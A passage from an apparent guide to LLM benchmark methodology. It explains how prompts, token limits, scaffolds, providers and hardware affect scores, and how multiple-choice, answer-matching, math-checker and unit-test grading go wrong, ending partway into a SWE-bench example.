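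Phi-4 did disobey an instruction, but whether that counts as a model failure depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. It is a real failure for a company that feeds the output into another program, but in a test of science knowledge, counting it as a wrong answer is a grading error. Mehta also capped outputs at 24 tokens, which is too short for the template that asked for reasoning before the answer, so some of the unreadable outputs may be truncated responses from models that were following instructions.

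### What remains in newer models

For reasoning models, the choice of prompt template now seems to matter little on simple questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts: a bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with only the letter. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores this high leave little room for change, but a small model that scored about 57% was almost as steady. Another small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts on a separate test of just 77 questions, but this apparent effect disappeared on the larger set.

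Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found more sensitivity. They altered prompts in ways that kept the meaning and recorded the largest drop within each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or missing words, extra spaces | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Characters added before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
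| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures probably overstate the problem for a benchmark designer. Each is the worst result from several variants that were run only once, so it includes some bad luck. The models had to reply with a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The largest drops also came from damaged wording, which matters for a product whose users make typing mistakes, but a sensible template would not introduce such damage. Limited reasoning does not explain all of the loss, though. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to think step by step, the average loss from the most harmful wording changes shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Among six open-weight models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

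They also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let *q* be the share of prompt variants under which the model gets a given item right, and *p* its overall accuracy. Then

prompt share = average of *q*(1 − *q*) over all items / *p*(1 − *p*).

For a model with 90% accuracy, the share is 0 if the model fails the same tenth of the items under every variant, and 1 if it fails each item under a tenth of the variants. The share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. The share also includes ordinary randomness between runs, since each variant ran only once.

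### Reasoning effort and token limits

Settings outside the prompt can affect results more than the prompt itself. In the law school test, turning off the thinking phase lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, more than any prompt change did for the same models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that developers of open reasoning models had no shared standard for temperature, software or the number of repeated runs.

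If the token limit is too low, answers that a model didn't have room to finish are marked wrong. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, and some hosts do not allow that many. Agents need far more tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the token budget, and that models solved about 8% of the tasks only at high budgets. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a low limit can also understate progress between models.

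More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all models stopped improving within the standard budget, according to The Decoder. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI sets the limit so high that models reach it only when something has gone wrong, such as an endless loop. A limit this high is generally a good choice when the aim is to measure ability rather than token efficiency.

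### Scaffolds

Epoch AI calls the scaffold the most important choice in setting up an agent benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A larger gap appeared on CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Correcting grading errors and removing one impossible task raised the Claude Code score to 95%. The older Opus 4.1, however, scored almost 10 points higher with the standard scaffold. The benchmark's team isn't sure why the two models differed. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the standard scaffold's detailed instructions,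 written for weaker models, may have limited a stronger one.

Commercial scaffolds do not always outperform simpler ones. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared two commercial scaffolds with the simpler ones METR normally uses to measure how long a task agents can complete. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no clear advantage, and OpenAI's Codex gave GPT-5 none either. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the result. METR notes that companies build these products for people who check in on the work. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

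### Providers and hardware

Most evaluators reach a model through an API, an interface that software uses to send requests to a provider's computers. The choice of interface can affect scores. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and some host it better than others. Epoch AI ran popular open models on GPQA Diamond through many providers and found differences between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or truncated answers, or enforced lower token limits than they advertised. Requests for gpt-oss through one provider lost the reasoning setting, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance. The problems were worst for newly released models, which are the ones people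 most want to test.

Results on agent benchmarks also depend on the computer the agent works on. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks come with recommended amounts of memory and processing power. It tested six configurations, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit. Under strict enforcement, the system shut down any task that exceeded its allocation even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors.

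Tripling the allowance cut those errors to 2.1% but did not significantly change the success rate, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by another 1.6 points but increased success by almost 4 points, because the extra memory was now helping the agent solve tasks. In one task, some models start by installing large statistics packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less. Agents whose methods need few resources therefore do better under a tight limit, while a generous limit helps those that can make good use of more.

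Scores differed by 6 points between strict enforcement of the limit and no limit. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, increasing memory fivefold added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the configurations match.

Reproducing a published score before testing anything new catches many of these faults. The Center for AI Safety did this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, matching OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. A mismatch does not show which setting is wrong, but it gives the evaluator a reason to investigate.

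### One fixed prompt or the best prompt for each model

An evaluator can give every model the same prompt and settings, or look for the best ones for each model. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK and the US, recommends choosing based on the purpose of the evaluation. Either way, the grading criteria should be the same for all models.

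A fixed setup measures how models perform under one stated set of conditions. It suits leaderboards and tracking progress over time, because a change in score can't come from a change in the prompt. But the same conditions can favour one model over another. With the standard scaffold on CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored nine points lower than Opus 4.1, so a reader of that leaderboard would have concluded that the newer model was worse.

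Tuning the setup for each model gives a better estimate of what it can do. Evaluators of dangerous abilities need to do this because a malicious user can tune prompts too. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques: improving prompts, providing tools and scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

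Tuning the prompt and settings makes the score depend partly on the evaluator's effort. A model may score low only because nobody found the right prompt. If a developer tunes its own model but runs its rivals on default settings, the difference in scores is partly due to the extra tuning.

A company choosing a model for a product should test the candidates with the prompt, tools and budget it intends to use, even if that prompt is neither neutral nor the best possible. For general comparisons, Sclar and colleagues proposed reporting the range of scores over several plausible prompt formats, which requires more runs but shows whether a model's lead depends on the template.

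### Tuning without inflating the score

An evaluator who tries many prompts on the test items and reports the best score will overestimate the model, even if all the prompts are equally good. Suppose a model's expected score on 200 items is 70% under each of ten prompts. If the ten scores varied independently, each would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the highest would be about 75% on average.

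In practice the scores are not independent, because every prompt is tested on the same items, and the scores differ only because of items whose result changes between prompts. If half of the variance comes from the prompt, as Romanou and colleagues found for most open-weight models, the best score averages about 73.5%, and if a quarter does, about 72.5%. On new items, the best-scoring prompt would average 70% again.

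Tuning the prompt by hand can inflate the score further. An evaluator who sees the model misread 2.5 hours might add "2.5 hours is not 2 hours and 50 minutes" to the prompt. The model will then pass that item but be no better at converting days or seconds.

To prevent this, the International Network's guide recommends splitting the items into three non-overlapping sets. The evaluator reads two to five exploratory items closely to see how the model behaves and whether the harness works. The evaluator then compares prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which the evaluator does not look at until tuning is over. The reported score comes only from this set. If the evaluator sees that score and then changes the prompt, the evaluation set has become part of the tuning set.

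Splitting a small benchmark makes the final score less precise. With 200 items, an evaluation set of 50 gives a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is larger than the inflation the split prevents. The guide treats its percentages as a rule of thumb because the number of items in each set is what matters, so a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning. For a small one, it may be better to tune on similar items from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for the final run. Near-duplicates, such as the two halves of a contrastive pair, should go into the same set. Otherwise, the evaluator is in effect tuning on the evaluation items.

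## Scoring multiple-choice and short answers by matching

Matching rules are the cheapest graders, but they all have difficulty because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "150 minutes", "two and a half hours" and "2 h 30 min" are the same answer, and no simple rule recognises every variant. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the Key Problem. Language models are the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing, but they are also what the benchmark is testing.

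Multiple choice avoids the problem by listing the permitted answers in advance, so the grader only has to compare two letters. The harness still has to identify the option the model chose, which it can do from the model's probabilities or its written answer.

### Reading a choice from probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a harness can use these probabilities without generating any text. In letter scoring, the prompt contains the question and the lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The harness looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice.

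Full-text scoring uses the wording of the options instead. The harness appends each option to the prompt in turn and computes the probability of the whole text. For an option with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ after a prompt *x*, the log-probability is a sum over tokens:

log P(*y* | *x*) = log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁).

The option with the highest total is the model's choice. In the "cloze" version of this method, the prompt contains only the question, so the options never appear together.

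Each extra token adds a negative number to an option's total log-probability, so long options tend to lose. Suppose the question is why nails rust. The option "Heat" is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and "Iron reacts with oxygen" is four tokens at −0.8 each, or −3.2 in total. "Heat" therefore scores higher on the raw totals. Dividing each total by its number of tokens gives −2.0 and −0.8, so the right answer wins.

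Models split text into tokens differently, so some harnesses divide an option's log-probability by its length in bytes. Another method takes the option's log-probability after the question and subtracts its log-probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:", so that an option doesn't score higher just for being a common phrase. No method is best for every test. Length normalisation can favour a long wrong option made of stock phrases, because its later words are easy to predict.

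Whether a model is scored on answer letters or on the full text of the answers (cloze scoring) can determine whether it does better than chance. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. It scored 72.4% with cloze scoring but 26.5%, about the level of chance, with letters. Mistral-7B did better with letters on the harder ARC-Challenge, scoring 72.4%, compared with 50.1% with cloze scoring.

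### Reading a choice from written text

The alternative is to let the model write an answer and search it for the chosen option. *ABCD* (2026) describes a typical sequence of search patterns for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The program looks for the phrase "answer is", then for "Answer:", then for any of the options anywhere in the output. If all fail, it takes the last sentence. If the model gave no answer, the program picks an option at random, which earns credit about one time in ten.

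Parsing suits current models better than probability scoring because many commercial APIs do not return the necessary probabilities, and reasoning models need to write out their working before they choose.

### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences between three programs for running MMLU.

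The benchmark's original code used letter scoring. HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, required the correct letter to be the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary. If a model's most probable next token was "Zygote" but the correct letter was more probable than the other three letters, the original code marked the item correct and HELM marked it wrong. EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, scored the full text of each option together with its letter.

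| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B scored lower than both LLaMA models under two of the programs and higher than both under the third. The prompts also differed slightly (EleutherAI's left out a line naming the subject), so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their code to match the original.

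### Correcting for guessing

A model that picks at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right. To correct for this, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability *c* of guessing correctly. Its score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

A score of 40% on four-option questions becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%.

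The correction doesn't change the order of models on a single test whose questions all have the same number of options. It matters when someone averages or compares scores from different tests. A raw score of 30% becomes 7% with four options but 22% with ten. The correction can also confuse people who don't know about it. The forum post *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores* reports a measured score of 18.61% for Llama-2-7B on MMLU-Pro, while the leaderboard showed 9.57%. Applying the correction to the first number, with chance at 10%, gives the second.

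Models' guesses are often better than random. A model that always rules out two of four options and guesses between the other two scores 50%, and still gets 33% after the correction. Scores below chance become negative, so Yi-34B-Chat's 15% on GPQA Diamond becomes −13%.

### Bias towards option positions

Some models favour a particular letter or position when they are unsure. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured this by putting the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst position, with extended thinking turned off.

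| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five worked examples | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Reasoning before answering usually shrinks the gap, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was even less biased in its thinking mode. Worked examples can widen the gap, perhaps because some letters are the correct answer more often than others in those examples. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a larger average gap across four prompts than the 32-billion one. English results also don't carry over to other languages. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese.

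The usual remedy is to shuffle the options so that the correct answer appears equally often in each position. A model that picks "A" whenever it is unsure then scores no better than chance on those questions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that some open-source frameworks instead put the correct answer at A by default, and that reordering the options or moving the correct answer changed most models' GPQA Diamond scores by more than five points.

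Shuffling the options removes the average advantage of any one position, but individual answers can still change with the order. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that models' rankings on MMLU were highly sensitive to small changes such as reordering the options. An evaluator can instead run each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears in every position, and average the results to balance out the bias. A stricter method gives credit only if all four answers are correct, which random guessing achieves on average once in 256 questions.

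*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) treats accuracy and sensitivity to option order as separate properties, since improving one may not improve the other. It cites a method that made answers fully independent of option order but left accuracy essentially unchanged. In other work it cites, removing the option letters reduced the bias but usually lowered accuracy.

### "None of these" and longer lists

In ordinary multiple choice, a model can choose the least bad option without being able to answer the question. A "none of these" option makes this harder. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in MMLU and another exam set. Models lost between 10% and 92.5% of their original accuracy, and some did worse than random guessing. The study attributes this mainly to memorisation, but also suggests that the models had learned from their training data that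 such options are rarely right. The drop in score alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

"None of these" should be correct about as often as any other option. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, used it to replace the correct answer in one question out of *k*, where *k* is the number of options, and a wrong answer in the rest. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of these" in 58% of the questions where that was correct, and 85% of its "none of these" answers were correct, so it chose the option too rarely.

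Designers can also add more wrong options. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reduced the chance of a lucky guess to 1%. Google's Gemini models remained reliable, but two other models that had been nearly perfect with few options lost about 70 points in the hardest conditions. Some of that loss may come from difficulty searching a long list rather than missing knowledge.

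### Answering from the options alone

A correct option may differ from the wrong ones in ways unrelated to the question. In the original TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, picking the odd one out was often enough to find the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. The last column shows the results after the correction for guessing.

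| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU, but a model trained to answer from the options alone can get more of its questions right. MMLU-Pro's designers used GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional wrong options, which may have left patterns that a trained model can detect. A model without this training does not necessarily use these patterns, and Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it was shown only the options. Raman and colleagues likewise found that nearly all the non-reasoning models they prompted with options alone did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU after correction for guessing. Reasoning models were better than non-reasoning models at answering from the options alone.

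Models can still use knowledge when they answer from the options alone, without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined what reasoning models wrote in this setting. Some relied on shallow cues, but others recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed the missing question and answered it.

Options help even more when the model also sees the question. A model asked to solve *x*³ = 2*x* + 21 with the options 2, 3, 4 and 5 can try each number instead of solving the equation. A model that calculates a wrong value can also choose the nearest option. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found cases in which models wrote that their result was not among the options, picked the closest one and got credit.

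Raman and colleagues measured this advantage across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. If a model's accuracy without options is *F*, and it guesses at random among *k* options whenever it would otherwise fail, its expected multiple-choice score is *F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*. They call any accuracy above this score "exploitation". For example, a model with 60% accuracy in free text should score 70% with four options. If it scores 90%, its exploitation is 20 percentage points.

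Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options before reasoning. However, a strict program graded the free-text answers, and every correct answer it rejected would have widened the gap. Choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded only when given options.

A partial remedy for models that can answer without reasoning is to ask the question without options, let the model work out an answer, then show the options and ask for only a letter. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice was a good proxy for free-text performance under this procedure. The procedure works less well for reasoning models, which reason again once the options appear.

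Multiple choice can inflate scores without changing rankings. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on 850 pairs of results, each from the same question asked with and without answer options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without, but the chatbots ranked in the same order. Multiple choice was good enough for choosing between these chatbots, but not for estimating how often a user would get a correct answer.

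### Answer matching

Removing the options eliminates these shortcuts but brings back the Key Problem. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model answers without options and a second model, the matcher, compares the response with the reference answer. The matcher only has to decide whether the two answers agree, which is usually easier than deciding whether an answer is correct.

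To test this, human graders marked answers from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The graders saw the reference answers and could use web search and calculators. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following…"), so the comparison used only the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both graders judged to be specific enough and to have a single correct answer.

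Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π to measure agreement with human grades, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even the small Qwen3-4B, used as a matcher, came close to the agreement between two people, and larger matchers fell within the range of human disagreement. Multiple choice agreed much less with the human grades. Models that judged the answers without seeing the reference also agreed much less, mostly because they accepted wrong answers.

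They also ran the comparison on difficult MATH problems, where a rule-based checker supplied the correct grades:

| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Model says true or false to each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

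This comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice because multiple choice required a new attempt, whereas the matchers graded the same response as the checker. A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but that would not explain why, in 85% of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model passed an item it had failed in free text. The true-or-false method shows why agreement on individual items matters. It put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but often passed and failed different items.

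Answer matching also changed the rankings. Models that rose included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while WizardLM 2 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 were among those that fell. On GPQA Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points and the best model reached only 60%. The test had looked nearly saturated, but with these lower scores it could again distinguish between models of the time.

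Across 17 models, answer matching cost about the same as multiple choice or less, depending on the matcher, even though it adds a grading step. Models wrote longer responses when given options because they often solved the problem first and then, if their answer was not listed, tried again or checked the options one by one. These longer responses cost more than the matching did.

The method needs questions with one correct answer. Selecting them removed more than half of the questions overall and shifted the mix towards science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

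### Extracting a short answer

When the answer is a number, a name or a formula, a program can often do the matching without a second model. It extracts the answer from the output, normalises it to remove differences that don't matter, then compares it with the reference.

Extraction usually relies on a marker specified in the prompt, such as "Final answer:" or a box around the result. If the marker is missing, many programs take the last number. They can also extract an intermediate result instead of the answer, which caused two of the four errors that *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) found in 300 test cases. Number formats that vary by language can cause errors too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes an extractor that treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it would read "1.000", which means one thousand in German, as 1.

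A carefully built extractor can be very reliable. For *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), researchers checked 500 responses by hand and found that their program extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. They excluded the remaining responses when calculating accuracy because most were extremely long, repeated themselves endlessly or gave contradictory answers. This choice is questionable because it doesn't penalise a model for rambling on hard questions.

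Simpler extractors do much worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% on GSM8K when one strict search pattern extracted its answers and 75.5% when a model extracted them.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) separated errors in extracting an answer from errors in comparing it with the correct one, for 36 open models on 15 tasks. A model supplied the reference grades, and people agreed with it on 97.5% of a sample. On mathematics, pattern matching lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's measured accuracy by 30.4 points, 29 of them because the program couldn't find the answer. On multiple choice, Qwen3-32B lost 23.8 points, nearly all in the comparison step, and fell about 18 places in the ranking.

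### Comparing it with the reference

Normalisation typically converts text to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and articles. Matching rejects correct answers when normalisation misses harmless differences in notation. *TinyV* (2025) lists mathematical examples, such as "f(x) = 2 x" against "f(x)=2x", or "+∞" against "∞". Excessive normalisation can make different answers look the same. For example, a rule that deletes the article "a" turns "Vitamin A" into "vitamin". According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), one widely used mathematics checker could drop the exponent when parsing *a*², leaving only *a*.

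Exact match on the normalised text works well for dates and whole numbers but rejects "JFK" when the reference is "John F. Kennedy".

Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words, and many reading-comprehension benchmarks use it. Precision is the share of the output's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the output. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

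Suppose the question is how long a film lasts and the reference is "150 minutes":

| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "about 150 minutes" | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| "160 minutes" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| "two and a half hours" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer gets half credit, and a correct answer in other words gets none.

A tolerance on numeric answers allows for rounding. Without one, a checker rejects 0.4667 when the reference is 7/15. The environmental science study accepted computed values within 5% of the reference, which is reasonable for a calculated concentration. But if the reference is the year 1912, a 5% tolerance accepts any year from 1817 to 2007.

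Raman and colleagues instead rounded the reference answer to the same number of significant figures as the model's answer. If the reference is π, this rule accepts "3" but rejects "3.15", although 3.15 is closer to π. The rule penalises false precision but rewards a model for giving fewer digits.

Symbolic equivalence tests whether two formulas are equal. Software such as SymPy, a Python library for algebra, converts both answers into expressions, then often checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. This method can recognise that (*x* + 1)² equals *x*² + 2*x* + 1, which exact match cannot. It fails when equality depends on context, as with 0.5π and 90° in geometry, or 3 hours and 180 minutes.

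Checking only for equivalence can also accept answers that should be marked wrong. If the task is to solve *x*² − 5*x* + 6 > 0, the answer "all *x* for which *x*² − 5*x* + 6 > 0" describes the same set as the reference, "*x* < 2 or *x* > 3". *Beyond Theorem Proving* counts this answer as wrong because it repeats the question without solving it.

### How often mathematics checkers err

Developers use the same checkers to grade benchmarks and to reward models during training, so several teams have measured their errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems with more complicated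 answers. On general science questions, the checkers accepted fewer than 60% of the correct answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the same tendency to reject correct answers. In one audit it cites, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

Whether a checker accepts a correct answer depends heavily on how the user configures it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested checkers on pairs of equivalent answers, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs. Across four configurations, the acceptance rate ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The pairs came from rewriting reference answers, so the rates may differ for answers that models actually give.

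Gupta and Joshi also describe a checker from the same audit that made the opposite error. It accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect and would be a serious fault in a counting problem.

Designers can catch many of these faults before testing any model by running the checker on the reference answers, several rewordings of them, and some near misses. Raman and colleagues ran their grader on the correct answers and used free-text scoring only for the questions it could handle.

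Because rules rarely accept wrong answers, Huang and colleagues suggest using a model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject. This recovered about three percentage points of the correct answers, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model specifically to compare answers. Its grades on MATH were right 93.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for pattern matching.

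### Submitting a typed answer

Another solution is to have the model submit its answer in a form that a program can use directly. In FrontierMath, the prompt states the type of the answer, often a whole number or a SymPy expression. The model can reason and run code within its token budget. It then calls a tool named "submit_answer" and passes it a short Python function that takes no inputs and returns the answer. Epoch AI's harness runs the function for up to 30 seconds and grades the value it returns.

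With this method, nobody has to guess which number in a long output is the final answer or whether a full stop marks thousands or decimals. The model can write a very large number as a Python expression, then print and check its value before submitting it.

A model still scores zero if it solves the problem but never calls the tool, or if its function is too slow. To reduce missing submissions, the harness requires the model to submit in its next message once it has used 660,000 of its million tokens. Answers that are expressions may still need a test of symbolic equivalence. The method also requires some skill with tools and Python, which is reasonable for current frontier models but could understate a small model's mathematical ability. It excludes problems whose answer is a proof or an explanation.

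### Overlap scores for longer text

Translations and summaries have no single short answer to extract, so for many years researchers scored them by counting the words and short phrases each output shared with a reference text. BLEU, designed for translation, measures how much of the output's wording is in the reference. ROUGE, designed for summaries, originally measured how much of the reference's wording is in the output. Both take little compute and are in principle reproducible, although Biderman and colleagues note that researchers often fail to document the settings they used.

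These scores have the same weakness as F1, and it gets worse with longer texts, which can be worded in more ways. Suppose the reference is "The company raised its prices in March." The sentence "The company cut its prices in March" shares six of its seven words with the reference but means the opposite. "In March the firm began charging more" is correct but shares only three.

Matching can penalise a model for writing too much even when the expected answer is only a few words. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues graded answers about reading passages with ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 nearly always followed the requested format but lost 30.8 points, mainly because its answers were longer than the reference answers.

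Word overlap with a reference was a more useful measure when systems wrote clumsy text and a closer match usually meant a better output. Current models write fluent text that can be correct even if it shares few words with the reference, or wrong even if it shares nearly all of them. Designers of benchmarks with long outputs have therefore turned to test suites for code, and to human or model graders with rubrics for most other text.

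## Scoring by running tests on the result

A grader can score code by running it and checking what it does. Comparing the code with a reference text works badly, because two correct programs may share almost no lines. If an item asks for a function that converts hours to minutes, the grader can call the function with 2.5 and check that it returns 150, however it is written. This check is a unit test, and a collection of unit tests is a test suite.

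A test suite covers only the inputs its author included. A function that always returns 150 would pass this test, so the designer should add other inputs, such as 0.25 hours. Fuzz testing generates inputs automatically and compares the program's outputs with those of a correct program, but it can miss cases too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined KernelBench, in which models write programs for graphics chips. Its fuzz tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape or memory layout. Programs that would have failed on other shapes still passed, which inflated the share graded correct by about 31 percentage points.

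### Checking the final state

Many agents change something other than code, such as when they book flights, edit websites or move files. The grader then compares the final state of the database, website or file system with the state a successful attempt should leave.

If a task has several acceptable outcomes, the reference has to include all of them. The grader should also check parts of the system that the agent had no reason to change. Otherwise, an agent that books the right flight but also deletes another customer's reservation will pass.

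The grader must also distinguish success from doing nothing. In tau-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

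State checks can also score good agents too low. OSWorld, a test of computer use, included browser tasks on live websites. The sites later changed, which broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 points. A frozen copy of each site would have prevented this.

### One SWE-bench item

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its items from open-source software projects on GitHub, where users report bugs in "issues" and developers propose fixes in "pull requests", often with new tests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and selected those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran the new tests before and after applying each fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294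 items.

One item comes from the algebra library SymPy. The reported bug is that the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashes on "(2*x)/(x-1)". The model receives the bug report and the whole repository as it stood before the fix. It has to find the fault and edit the code. Its edits form a patch, a list of the lines to change.

The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen:

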